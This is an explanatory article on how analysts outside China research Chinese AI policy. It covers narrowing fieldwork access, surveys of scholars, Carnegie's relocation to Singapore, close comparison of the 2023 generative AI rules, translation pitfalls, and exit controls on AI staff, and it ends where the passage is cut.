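# Researching China's AI policy from outside China

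## How far has access to China narrowed for foreign researchers?

China's AI policy consists of the laws, draft rules, technical standards, industrial plans and official practices through which the Chinese state promotes and controls artificial intelligence. Many of the people who explain it to foreign readers work at universities and think tanks outside China. They once learned much of their trade through fieldwork, or research inside China. They lived there for a time, found a local partner institution and interviewed officials, academics and company staff. Fieldwork can also include observation and archival research. The alternative is document research, which relies on public texts such as laws, drafts, speeches, standards, papers, company filings and social media posts.

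Fieldwork depends on access, the practical ability to enter China, meet people there and obtain material. Access can be partial, as when a researcher gets a visa but can't use the archive, or can use the archive but every interviewee declines to meet. The authorities can also withdraw access they have granted.

### What fieldwork gave an AI policy analyst

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator for online content and generative AI, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and a final version that July. The final version was looser in several places, and six other agencies signed it alongside the CAC. Anyone abroad can compare the two texts and list the changes, but cannot learn from them which agency asked for which change, who wrote the text, or whether a ministry's complaint counted for more than a company's. People who took part in the drafting know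 these things, and some of them used to tell visiting researchers about them.

Chinese rules require some companies to file a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. Companies have little reason to publish how long the filing takes, what officials ask for or which requirements both sides ignore, so researchers need to ask compliance departments.

Good work is possible without such conversations. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, broke each of China's AI regulations into its component parts and used these to model how the country makes AI policy. Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this approach "reverse engineering". The natural way to check such a model is to interview someone who drafted the rules.

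Interviews can also mislead. An official may exaggerate their office's role, and a company lawyer may describe compliance as smoother than it is. Their value is in triangulation, which means testing a claim against independent sources. An analyst who loses access to interviews has one fewer source to check against and may miss errors that interviews would have caught.

### The laws that raised the risk

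Ariane Knüsel, a historian at the University of Fribourg who has studied China since 2005, puts the turning point at 2014 and 2015 in Swissinfo's *Why Swiss China scholars can’t build the China expertise they need*. The article's author stayed anonymous for security reasons. Before 2014, foreign social scientists could generally do fieldwork, though some topics were off limits, such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and abuses in Tibet. Controls on foreign surveys are older, and *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (Ito, Lim and colleagues, 2026) treats a set of measures from 2004 as an early sign of tightening.

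| Year | Measure | Where it touches research |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Measures for the Administration of Foreign-Related Surveys | Tighter control over survey work by foreign researchers |
| 2014, revised 2023 | Counter-Espionage Law | Exposes people to investigation over material they collect; the 2023 revision extends espionage from state secrets and intelligence to other documents, data and materials that bear on national security and interests |
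| 2015 | National Security Law | Defines national security broadly |
| 2016, in force January 2017 | Law on foreign non-governmental organisations (NGOs) | Requires an official Chinese sponsor; lets police question administrators, search premises and seize files |
| 2021 | Data Security Law | Restricts the transfer of data abroad, above all "important" and "core" data |
| 2021 | Personal Information Protection Law | Restricts the transfer abroad of information about identifiable people, which can include interview records |
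| 2025 | Network Data Security Regulations | Add detailed rules for handling and exporting data |

Apart from the 2004 measures, none of these mainly targets research, but their key terms are vague. Notes from a talk with an engineer about chip supply, or with an official about a quarrel between ministries, might count as material that bears on national security and interests, and the researcher has no reliable way to find out beforehand. In 2019 China's Ministry of State Security detained Nobuo Iwatani, a professor of Chinese history at Hokkaido University. The data laws did not exist then, so they cannot explain his detention, but they have since given researchers more to worry about.

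They have also changed how institutions behave. In 2022 the Swiss National Science Foundation suspended its bilateral collaborative projects with China. Laure Ognois, who heads its international cooperation, said the new data legislation would let Chinese authorities access, use and modify data without the applicants' consent. According to Swissinfo, the foundation funded an average of 70 projects a year with Chinese teams between 2015 and 2018, compared with 30 in 2025. Those totals are not limited to research on Chinese politics or policy, so they only loosely indicate how policy fieldwork changed. Researchers who never travel to China also lost some access in 2023, when the academic database China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) cut off part of its overseas service.

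### What the surveys measured

*Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (Greitens and Truex, 2019) provided the first systematic figures on how often China scholars experience repression. In May 2018, Greitens and Truex emailed 1,967 social scientists who study China from institutions in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand and Hong Kong, and received 562 complete responses (28.6 per cent). The survey covered thirteen kinds of repression over the previous ten years. About 9 per cent of respondents, 51 people, said that the authorities had "invited them to tea", the usual euphemism for questioning. About 5 per cent had had difficulty getting a visa, and twelve people believed that China had blacklisted or banned them. Refusals of archival material were more common, affecting 26 per cent of those who used archives and 41 per cent of historians.

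For a policy analyst, the figures on access to people matter more than those on archives. Roughly two-thirds of the sample did interviews or participant observation, and 17 per cent of those researchers had seen an interviewee withdraw without explanation. Usually they could not tell whether an official had warned the interviewee off or something else had come up. Officials were more likely to approach a researcher's Chinese colleague or friend (12 per cent) than to warn the researcher directly (9 per cent). The pressure falls first on interlocutors, the people in or from China who talk to researchers, and they may bear more of the risk.

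Much of the constraint on researchers came from uncertainty. In Greitens and Truex's survey, two-thirds of respondents thought their own research was sensitive, although 57 per cent had had no repressive experience and 68 per cent had never received a direct sign that their topic was a problem. Visa decisions were somewhat related to research topic, whereas encounters with police inside China seemed to reflect local officials managing their own risks. Two people with the same project could therefore have quite different experiences in different cities.

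Seven years later Ito and colleagues adapted the questionnaire for Japan. In March 2025 they reached 574 of the 624 researchers on their list, and 362 of those reached (63.1 per cent) gave valid responses. Of these respondents, 27.1 per cent reported at least one incident during research in the past ten years. The authorities had approached Chinese acquaintances of 7.7 per cent, while 7.5 per cent had been refused at an archive and 6.6 per cent had had an interview cancelled. About 3 per cent reported physical threats or temporary detention. Separately, 21.8 per cent had encountered censorship or official instructions when they presented or published work in China.

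In response, a quarter of the researchers in the Japanese survey had avoided naming Chinese collaborators or sources in print, and a tenth had abandoned a project or publication because of its sensitivity. The detention of China scholars had affected the choice of methods for 29.3 per cent, which Ito and colleagues interpret as a move away from interviews and towards documents, remote work and existing data. Some researchers whom the authorities had never targeted were also affected.

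The Japanese survey found less interference than the first survey, but this is poor evidence that access has improved, because it may simply reflect fewer trips. Officials had approached the contacts of 12 per cent of respondents in the first survey and 7.7 per cent in the Japanese one, and the figures for cancelled interviews were about 12 per cent and 6.6 per cent. Nearly half of the Japanese sample works in history, literature or philosophy, and scholars of literature and philosophy reported little interference. More important, 64.9 per cent of the Japanese respondents had not made a research visit to mainland China since the Wuhan lockdown of January 2020, so they could not have been turned away from an archive there in that time.

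The response rates could bias the comparison in the same direction. If people with bad experiences were more likely to respond, the 2018 survey would overstate the problem more than the later one, because its response rate was lower. Nationality also complicates the comparison. Ito and colleagues write that about half of the 2018 respondents were Chinese citizens, but this seems inconsistent with the original paper. There, six visa refusals make up 1.2 per cent of the non-citizens, which implies that about 500 of the 562 respondents were non-citizens. Both surveys also asked about a ten-year period, so the periods overlap by about three years. Measuring a trend would require asking the same people, or at least similar people, the same questions after a similar amount of time in China.

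More recent evidence comes from a survey of 89 foreign correspondents in February and March 2026, reported in the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China's *Media Freedoms Report 2025* (2026). Police or other officials had obstructed 64 per cent of them while they were reporting, and 77 per cent said that sources had declined interviews because they lacked permission to speak to foreign media. Almost a third said that sources had faced questioning or other repercussions afterwards, and 94 per cent said that conditions usually or almost always fall short of international standards. Reporters go to protests and accidents, publish within days and are watched by the authorities, so they probably meet these problems more often than academics do. But officials who need permission to talk to a newspaper are unlikely to feel free to talk to a think tank.

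Almost half of the correspondents said that the list of sensitive subjects had grown during the previous year. Emerging technologies, the addition most relevant to AI, joined it along with trade disputes, population trends and the state of the economy.

None of the three surveys gives separate results for analysts of AI policy. The two closest groups in the Japanese data are political science and law, and economics, business and public policy. In the first group, 19.7 per cent said Chinese authorities had told them their research was sensitive, compared with only 8.3 per cent in the second. Yet 13.9 per cent of the second group reported serious direct pressure such as interrogation or detention, one of the highest rates in the survey. Ito and colleagues suggest that Japanese economists are more visible because they have long conducted local interviews. If that is right, the risk depends on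 the method at least as much as the topic, and the economists' figures are more relevant than the political scientists' to an AI analyst who interviews company staff.

### From Beijing to Singapore: the Carnegie case

On 14 April 2010 the Carnegie Endowment (2010) announced a joint research center with Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy. Paul Haenle, a former China director on the White House National Security Council staff, directed it. Yan Xuetong, a leading Chinese scholar of international relations, headed the management board, and another Tsinghua academic was deputy director. The center's subjects were nuclear security, trade, climate and regional crises.

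Five years later the center had fourteen scholars in Beijing, eleven of them Chinese, according to Haenle's *A Reference Point for Internationalizing Chinese Think Tanks* (2015). Another eleven Carnegie scholars often flew in. The center took foreign visitors to research institutes in Chongqing, Tianjin and Shanghai, and ran track 1.5 and track 2 dialogues. In a track 2 dialogue, non-officials from two or more countries discuss policy questions, usually with the press excluded; in track 1.5, some officials join. Founders Pledge's *Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy*, a recommendation to donors, described the center as the only organisation reporting on Chinese foreign policy in English from inside China. That claim is promotional and may be overstated, but it shows what supporters thought they were funding.

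The arrangement gave a foreign institution a base in China but limited what it could do there. Tsinghua had an equal say in the agenda and approved the center's activities, and staff followed their Chinese colleagues' advice on how to avoid sensitive matters, as Haenle openly explained. AI was also a late and minor part of the work. Haenle did not include it among the research areas he listed in 2015, though the center later joined the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits concerned with the technology, according to Partnership on AI's *Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy*.

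China then passed a law on foreign NGOs. Fortune (2016) reported that it would affect about 7,000 groups, including the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center. The law's police powers drew particular criticism, and Associated Press' *China passes law tightening controls on foreign nonprofits* reported objections from American and European officials and from business and academic organisations.

By 2022 the operation had a new name that did not mention Tsinghua, and the Carnegie Endowment's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) lists Haenle as director of "Carnegie China." Haenle moved to Singapore, and Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, listed the director as a visiting fellow at the National University of Singapore. The Singapore center is usually said to have opened in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) confirms that Carnegie China "is now registered in Singapore" and will base its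 business operations there, but gives no date for the registration.

Carnegie gives no reason for the end of its joint center with Tsinghua. It writes that it "shifted our operating model" towards a center anchored in East Asia more broadly. The NGO law took effect in January 2017, years before Carnegie reported the Singapore registration, so it may not explain the change. The pandemic, US-China relations, money, or a real wish to hear more from Southeast Asia could each have played a part, and Carnegie's statements do not favour one over another.

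In April 2022 the Carnegie Endowment said bluntly that Russia had forced it to close its Moscow center after twenty-eight years, and its president regretted the decision in the *Statement on the Closing of the Carnegie Moscow Center* (2022). The 2024 report refers again to the "forced closure" in Moscow, one page before its mild account of the change in China. The contrast shows that Carnegie does not present its departure from Beijing as an expulsion, but not whether there was pressure, because an organisation that still needs Chinese visas and partners has good reason to be tactful.

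Carnegie still works with Chinese institutions. In September 2024 three of its scholars travelled to Beijing for a track 2 dialogue with the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua, so cooperation with its former host university continued in another form. It held a dialogue with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies in October. Carnegie China's list of China events includes two more meetings from 2026, one of which brought together Chinese, American and Southeast Asian think tanks. Damien Ma, who became director on 3 December 2025, works from Singapore, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Damien Ma Joins Carnegie China as Director* (2025) still refers to a "program of dialogues in China".

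Access has narrowed in that fewer foreign researchers now live in China. Most of the experts Carnegie China now lists specialise in Southeast Asia or in China's relations with it. Michael Pettis, an economist at Peking University, still lives in Beijing. Tong Zhao, who studies nuclear policy, used to work there but is now in Washington. A delegation that arrives for a two-day dialogue meets the people its host has invited. Fourteen scholars living in the city can also phone someone when a new regulation has just come out, which scheduled meetings can't replace.

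### Who still gets in

Other foreign institutions have stayed. Columbia University's center in Beijing has operated for seventeen years, and *Columbia Global Center Beijing Marks 17 Years* (Columbia Global Centers, March 2026) announced a move to new offices elsewhere in the city. Beijing has therefore not closed to American academic institutions as such. But a university center does different work from a foreign policy think tank, so its survival is little evidence of whether an official will discuss a draft rule.

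Individual researchers also still visit China. In the Japanese survey, 35.1 per cent of respondents had visited the mainland for research since January 2020, a period that includes nearly three years of pandemic border controls. Scholars of economics, business and public policy went more often than those in political science and law. But the question counted conferences and site visits, which are much shorter than a year at a Chinese university. Ito and colleagues report Truex's argument that sustained fieldwork became nearly impossible after 2020. This is compatible with the survey result, because short trips have resumed while long stays mostly have not.

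Access also depends on the topic and the sponsor. Simona Grano of the University of Zurich, who gave up work on China's environmental governance in 2016, told Swissinfo that people in China have become less willing to speak with foreigners unless a major university initiative backs the project or the subject is not considered sensitive. The researchers who believed they were blacklisted in 2018 had worked on human rights, Tibet, Taiwan, elite politics or the Mao period.

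AI policy falls partly on each side of that line. Chinese institutions are willing to discuss it with Americans, and the Carnegie Endowment says its Asia scholars kept up back-channel dialogues between Chinese and American AI experts through 2024. But a Chinese participant can more easily justify a conversation about shared risks from advanced AI than one about which ministry lost an argument over a licensing rule. Analysts of domestic regulation most need the second kind of conversation.

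## What can be learned from Chinese documents read abroad?

Analysts abroad can read what Chinese ministries publish, even if they can't ask which ministry lost a policy dispute. Chinese agencies publish a great deal about AI, and companies and law professors add more. The table ranks the main types of document by how strongly each type shows what the state requires of AI developers, with the strongest evidence first.

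| Document | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | The legal duties in force on a given date and the agencies that signed them | Who wanted each duty, and how strictly officials enforce it |
| Technical standards | The tests and thresholds behind a vague duty | Whether companies meet them and regulators insist on them |
| CAC registration lists | That a named service completed its filing | Most of what the company submitted, and who failed |
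| Drafts for comment | What a regulator was ready to propose at that moment | Whether it expected to retreat |
| Leaders' speeches and party documents | The priorities that the leadership endorses | The content of any particular clause |
| Company posts and reports | The position a company wants the public to see | Its private lobbying and actual practice |
| Expert commentary | Which proposals are in circulation | Whether any official agrees |

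The order of the list would change if the question were where policy is heading. Party documents are weak evidence of what a developer must do today, but they can give early warning of new rules. Sheehan (2023) points out in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that the Communist Party's Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in December 2020. Within fourteen months, the CAC had published separate draft rules for each.

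Technical standards are among the more useful documents because they turn vague duties into numbers. According to Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a draft standard from October 2023 required each training dataset to contain less than 4 per cent objectionable content, and required acceptable answers to more than 90 per cent of sensitive prompts. A later national standard on training data from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The prefix GB/T in its number means that it is recommended, not compulsory. Sheehan reports that in 2023 regulators began to accept a company's registration only once the model satisfied them, so the distinction may matter little in practice.

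Registration lists are the only documents in the table that record how individual companies fared. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) count 238 generative AI services filed in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, and treat the rise as a sign of official confidence. But the generative AI measures took effect only on 15 August 2023. If the 2023 count began then, filings rose only from about 14 to about 20 a month. The lists also omit companies that gave up or are still waiting. Public entries contain only part of each filing, though Sheehan found a CAC user manual whose screenshots show further questions, including one about training datasets.

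### Tracing a clause to its origin

Sheehan's method of "reverse engineering" is to break a finished regulation into terms, concepts and requirements, then trace each one back through a "policy funnel" with four layers: economic and social events, the ideology of Xi Jinping and the Party, the "world of ideas" in which scholars, journalists and companies argue, and the bureaucracies that write the rule. Sheehan warns that ideas move back and forth between these layers, so the funnel is a guide to where to look rather than a fixed sequence.

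State media archives were enough to trace the name of the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. The term 算法推荐 ("algorithmic recommendation") was rare in state media between 2014 and 2016. In September 2017, the website of the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, ran articles three days in a row attacking such algorithms, and the news app Toutiao in particular. Sheehan concludes that the rules grew out of the Party's fear of losing control over which news people see.

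One clause in the same rules protects workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, which has little to do with the CAC's usual work on online content. Sheehan found a likely source in a September 2020 magazine exposé about couriers who ran red lights to meet their apps' deadlines. The State Council, China's cabinet, called for better delivery algorithms in July 2021, and the CAC's draft followed in August. The dates suggest a link, and advisers who had worked on the drafting confirmed to Sheehan that the article had prompted the clause. An engineering manager at a delivery platform said that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. Sheehan therefore used interviews to learn what documents show least well, which is the motive for a clause and its effect inside a company.

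Sheehan found where the term "deep synthesis" first appeared but could not confirm how it came to replace "deepfake" in the 2022 rules. The technology company Tencent promoted the term in a May 2020 report, and state media had never used it before. Tencent may have lobbied for the term, or officials may have adopted it without being lobbied.

Small administrative details help too. The CAC does not name the bureau that drafted a rule, but it names the bureau that receives comments, and Sheehan infers the drafter from that. It is easier to read too much into signatures. On the generative AI measures, the six agencies below the CAC appear in the State Council's usual order for its departments. That order explains why the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, signed second, which Singer and Sheehan give as one reason to think it gained influence over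 AI policy. The fact that the NDRC signed at all is still informative.

The method has had mixed success at forecasting. In 2023 Sheehan thought a draft national AI law could appear in late 2023 or 2024, but China delayed the law. He also suggested that the CAC's lead might weaken, which fits the later account of the NDRC's rise, but he named the science ministry as the agency that might gain.

### The draft and final generative AI measures

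The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) accepted comments on its draft from 11 April to 10 May 2023. The official text of the final version, the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), records that the CAC approved the measures on 23 May and that the agency heads signed them on 10 July.

A comparison should begin with the Chinese texts. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (Cai, 2023), prepared for the law firm Zhong Lun, sets them side by side. This saves a good deal of work because the drafters merged and renumbered articles. For example, the accuracy requirement moved from Article 4(4) to Article 4(5), while the clause on the quality of training data stayed at Article 7(4).

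The next step is to compare the wording of each matched pair. The English below comes from DigiChina's translation of the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and China Law Translate's translation of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
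|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take "effective measures" to increase "accuracy and reliability" |
| Quality of training data | Providers must be able to "ensure" four qualities, including accuracy and diversity | Providers take "effective measures" to "increase" the same four qualities |
| Copyright and other intellectual property in training data | The data must not contain infringing content | Providers must not infringe other people's lawful rights |
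| Banned content | "false information" | "fake and harmful information" |

The most important change in the clause on training data was from 保证 ("ensure") to 增强 ("increase"). Under the draft, a company would have broken the rule if its chatbot gave the wrong date for a battle, whereas under the final text a regulator would have to argue that the company's measures against errors were inadequate. In *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng describe this as a move from a duty about outcomes to a duty about conduct.

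DigiChina's translation has "veracity" where China Law Translate's has "truth", but both Chinese texts use the same word, 真实性. Someone comparing only the English versions would therefore see a change that was never made.

The last step is to read the other articles, which may strengthen or offset the change. The final text exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. It also drops the draft's own fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Sun and Zeng describe this as removing all references to fines, but companies can still be fined under the Cybersecurity Law and the other laws that the measures invoke.

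The comparison shows that within three months the CAC dropped an absolute standard of accuracy that no chatbot could have met, while the agencies kept accuracy and data quality as legal duties. It does not show who pressed for the change. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, had to infer what companies and lawyers submitted from their public statements. They later wrote that several changes "appear attributable" to feedback from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime and from research institutes, some of them tied to the industry ministry. Singer and Sheehan describe roundtables, articles by scholars, and quiet lobbying by Baidu. Neither account links a specific edit to a specific person or company.

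The CAC approved the measures on 23 May, only thirteen days after comments closed. It may have rewritten the text quickly or started rewriting before the deadline, or other agencies may have changed the text after the CAC approved it.

The comparison also cannot show how strict enforcement became. The July text loosened the rules on paper, but regulators tightened their approach later that year, treating registration more like a licence and drafting numerical tests for models.

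### Who translates and keeps track

DigiChina began as a translation project, and the State Council's 2017 plan for AI was one of its first major texts. A partnership with an AI ethics initiative of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center supported its early work. In June 2019 it became a joint project of Stanford University and New America, a Washington think tank. It translates selected laws, official commentary and corporate strategies on digital policy, and also publishes essays and expert forums. For the April 2023 draft, four translators and an editor produced the English text, consulting China Law Translate's version, and included the Chinese below it with a link to an archived copy. DigiChina was still running forums in 2025, when it collected scholars' readings of Xi's message to the Politburo on AI.

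Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 with funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It translates less prominent texts, such as technical standards and guides to state research grants, among others, and adds short notes on their significance. In its note to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a final standard, CSET describes what changed since the draft and questions whether officials can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry. CSET also translated a draft of the training-data standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and noted that it had not seen a public full text of the final version. A Chinese copy of that version, with the official number and dates, is now available through MLex, a regulatory news service, so anyone relying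 on the draft should check it against the final text.

Concordia AI, founded in Beijing in 2020, writes about Chinese AI safety from inside the country and convenes dialogues. Its main English publication is *State of AI Safety in China*, which first appeared in 2023 and had a new edition in 2025. It also publishes a newsletter and has surveyed how Chinese laboratories test their models. Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues recommend its work under almost every domestic policy heading in *China x AI Reference list* (2025). Being in China makes it easier for Concordia to follow local discussion and ask the people involved what a document means. But it is subject to the same data and espionage laws as its sources, and it needs good relations with institutions it writes about, so it may avoid writing about their disputes. Because it selects material with a focus on safety, someone who read nothing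 else could also overestimate how much of Chinese AI policy concerns catastrophic risk.

The zh-ai-community group on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, maintains the most up-to-date of these resources, *China AI Policy*. The index covers 40 documents from 2017 onwards, with English summaries for those that lack a translation. No funder is listed. The newest entry is a State Council document on AI and employment dated 23 October 2026. The index also includes the December 2025 draft and April 2026 final version of measures on human-like AI services, so a reader could repeat the comparison above on a newer rule. However, it omits the 2022 deep synthesis rules and, despite its description as an index of official documents, includes two scholars' proposals for an AI law.

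CSET's introduction to one of those proposals, Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, could cause the same confusion. It describes the text as a preliminary draft of China's proposed law that had circulated among legal scholars. Wagner and colleagues state that both proposals are unofficial. A reader who missed this could report a professor's suggestion as government policy.

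### Errors in translation and gaps in the record

Translators favour texts that seem important to foreign readers. An analyst may learn more about enforcement from a dull notice on how to complete a filing than from a speech, but the notice is less likely to be translated into English.

Some terms have no single English equivalent. 安全, for example, means both "safety" and "security". The training-data standard's official English title uses "security specification", while CSET's translation uses "safety specifications". CSET notes that the standard covers physical safety, disinformation and the censorship of criticism of the Party. Someone who counted Chinese "AI safety" rules by their English titles would mix these subjects together.

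Ordinary translation mistakes matter too. Article 6 of the final generative AI measures promotes the sharing of 算力, or computing power. China Law Translate renders this as "algorithm resources", and Sun and Zeng both quote the phrase and repeat it in their own analysis. Sharing algorithms is a very different policy from sharing chips. In Article 19, the same translation has "models" where the Chinese has 规模, "scale".

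With machine translation, people who don't know Chinese can read far more text, and they can catch mistakes like these by checking a second translation, human or machine. Wagner and colleagues warn that readers won't learn from machine translation why officials chose one phrase over another, which often depends on the phrase's history in Party language. They add that the government's own English versions sometimes differ meaningfully from the Chinese.

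Machine-written summaries can introduce errors. AGORA, a database of AI laws, presents China Law Translate's text of the final measures with an unreviewed, machine-generated summary. According to the summary, providers must "ensure content accuracy", which restores an idea the agencies had removed. The database also dates the proposal a year after the enactment. In a copy collected in October 2024, its entry for the draft, the Chinese central government's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), still described the measures as not yet enacted.

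Text of unknown origin is harder to deal with, because anyone can now generate a convincing "leaked draft" in good bureaucratic Chinese. *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies* (Messingschlager, 2026) recommends that researchers save the source, record when and how they obtained it, and compare it with independent material. The Australian National University's repository does part of this for the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), keeping a copy with the original web address and the date of access, 22 May 2023.

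Such copies matter because pages disappear. A study by Vincent Brussee, cited by Messingschlager, found that only about 80 per cent of links to Chinese policy documents still worked after two years. At a constant rate, fewer than half would still work after the seven years that Sheehan's traces cover, although copies often exist elsewhere. Databases can also close, as CNKI partly did in 2023. The California Digital Library announced the suspension that April, citing a government audit, and reported that access had returned by April 2024. The suspension began in the same month that Chinese scholars started debating the draft generative AI measures.

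Messingschlager argues that the gaps in the available documents are patterned. Unlike random gaps, these can bias researchers' conclusions as well as reduce their evidence. Brussee found that availability differs between policies that affect citizens' daily lives and policies that concern national security. If security documents are the harder ones to find, an analyst who counted the available AI documents would conclude that China regulates mainly to protect consumers, and collecting more of the same documents would not correct the error. Keeping a dated record of what disappears at least makes the pattern visible.

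### The lesson of Soviet studies

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Clouded Vision*, a first-person essay on the decline of academic exchange with China, recounts an earlier failure of research from a distance. Western specialists on the Soviet Union concentrated on Kremlin politics. Without access to archives or fieldwork, they could not test their assumption that the state controlled society almost completely, so they overlooked what Soviet citizens were doing and did not foresee the collapse. The essay describes a similar risk in "neototalitarian" accounts of China, which correctly identify tighter state control since 2012 but miss how people resist and adapt, and how this may influence the government.

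AI policy is well suited to document research because many of the people involved publish. Chinese companies release models that anyone can download and test, their researchers write papers, and law professors argue in public over particular clauses. Sheehan used such material to reject the view that policy is made from the top down, which is much like the view that misled the Soviet specialists. State media do not describe Xi as directing the AI regulations, and many provisions originated with academics and think tanks.

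Even so, some of this openness depends on fieldwork by other people. Chinese sociologists had spent years surveying couriers before a journalist drew on their work. Foreign readers benefited only because the sociologists and the magazine could publish. The views of couriers' strike leaders, whom police often detained, are much harder to find in print.

Companies also publish selectively, since they have commercial reasons to publicise a new model and few reasons to describe a dispute with a regulator. Some of their staff may have less freedom to talk than before. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that employees of DeepSeek, the company behind one of China's leading models, surrendered their passports because they knew things that could count as state secrets. The Soviet comparison is therefore stronger for lobbying and compliance, where companies and officials publish little, than for technical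 research and scholarly debate, where the public record is large.

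## What do meetings, short visits and remote interviews add?

Published sources contain little about lobbying and compliance, so analysts usually have to ask people about them. Few foreign researchers can still do this by living in China, so most rely on track 2 dialogues, conferences in third countries, short trips and video calls, each of which reaches a different group of Chinese contacts.

### Track 2 dialogues

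Carnegie China, now based in Singapore, runs a regular track 2 (non-official) series on US-China relations with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank affiliated with the city's government. Carnegie China says the series quickly brings together American and Chinese experts at critical moments "to produce timely analysis". These experts can explain how Beijing is likely to interpret a new American chip rule, but few of them will have drafted a rule on chatbots or filed a security assessment. The people who have are mostly serving officials and company staff, and track 2 meetings on foreign policy are not designed for them.

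Many such meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else was there. Reports on them use phrases like "a Chinese expert believes", so readers can't judge how close the expert was to the decision.

The American host gets contacts and material for its analysis, while the Chinese host gets a hearing in Washington and can tell its own government what the Americans said. Chinese participants speak in front of colleagues, which discourages them from straying far from the official position. But in a regular series of meetings, unlike a single one, an analyst hears the same people several times and can notice when their answers change.

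The International Dialogues on AI Safety, run by the non-profit Safe AI Forum, bring together senior computer scientists and governance scholars from China and the West. The participants publish a joint statement, which researchers can quote and the organisers can show to governments. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on several "red lines", one of which was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. The signatures are good evidence of what eminent Chinese scientists will endorse in public, but weak evidence of what the CAC intends, and they don't show which sentences someone resisted.

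### Conferences in third countries

Studying China from its edges is an old practice. The Harvard historian William Kirby told a July 2026 webinar that scholars relied on Hong Kong and Taiwan early in his career, when they had little access to the mainland, according to USCET's *Event recap*. (USCET is the US-China Education Trust, a non-profit.)

Singapore now has a similar role for AI. In April 2025 it hosted a conference of more than 100 people from eleven countries, which led to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University helped plan the conference. Singapore gains standing as a host that both sides accept. The document names its contributors, so anyone can cite it as a position they were willing to support, but citing their informal conversations requires their permission. The conference dealt with technical research,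 so it offers little help to someone studying how China licenses chatbots.

A Chinese engineer may speak more freely in Singapore than in Shanghai, but first has to get there.

### Who can leave China

In early 2025, Chinese authorities began warning leading AI entrepreneurs against travelling to the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The Journal reported that officials feared researchers would leak technical information, American companies would acquire valuable intellectual property, and the United States might detain executives as diplomatic leverage. DeepSeek staff began surrendering their passports at around the same time.

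By May 2026 the advice had become a requirement for some people. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* relays a Bloomberg report that people on strategically important AI projects at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, need official permission to leave the country.

The most recent reports date from late September. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, summarises a Bloomberg article of 28 September, which reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for short trips. Bloomberg added that this is not a blanket ban, and that it is unclear whether the requirement covers the families of all restricted staff. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, cites the same article as reporting that the authorities plan to add more people over time.

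These four outlets amount to a single source on the approval requirement, because all of them rely on Bloomberg, which relies on unnamed people. The reports are plausible and consistent over time, but a conference organiser can't use them to work out whether a particular guest will need permission.

The State Council's new exit rules are public and took effect on 15 September 2026. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that they allow the authorities to stop citizens who break technology import and export rules from leaving the country. Newtalk adds that the violation must be one that may endanger industrial or technological security. People who do something illegal abroad can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return. As reported, these provisions punish violations and don't require an engineer to get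 approval for a holiday, so they don't confirm the system that Bloomberg described. Chong Ja Ian, a scholar at the National University of Singapore and Carnegie China, told AFP that outsiders will learn how China applies the rules only once there are cases.

The main effect on research is selection bias. Suppose half the staff of Chinese AI laboratories think a licensing rule is too strict, but only people who defend the rule get permission to travel. A foreigner who meets four of them abroad will hear four defences, and meeting forty will only make the foreigner more confident in the same wrong impression. Nobody knows how strong this effect is, since officials may care far more about trade secrets than about opinions. But the restrictions clearly fall on the founders and senior engineers whom an AI analyst would most like to meet. Some academics are not free to travel either. According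 to Newtalk, earlier controls commonly covered executives of state companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some leading scholars.

### A short visit: Shanghai in July 2026

People who can't leave China can still meet visitors there. The World AI Conference (WAIC), held every July in Shanghai, brings together laboratory directors, chip companies, academics and foreign guests. The Chinese government also uses it to publicize its agenda. In 2026, Xi Jinping gave his first keynote in the event's nine years and promoted a new intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

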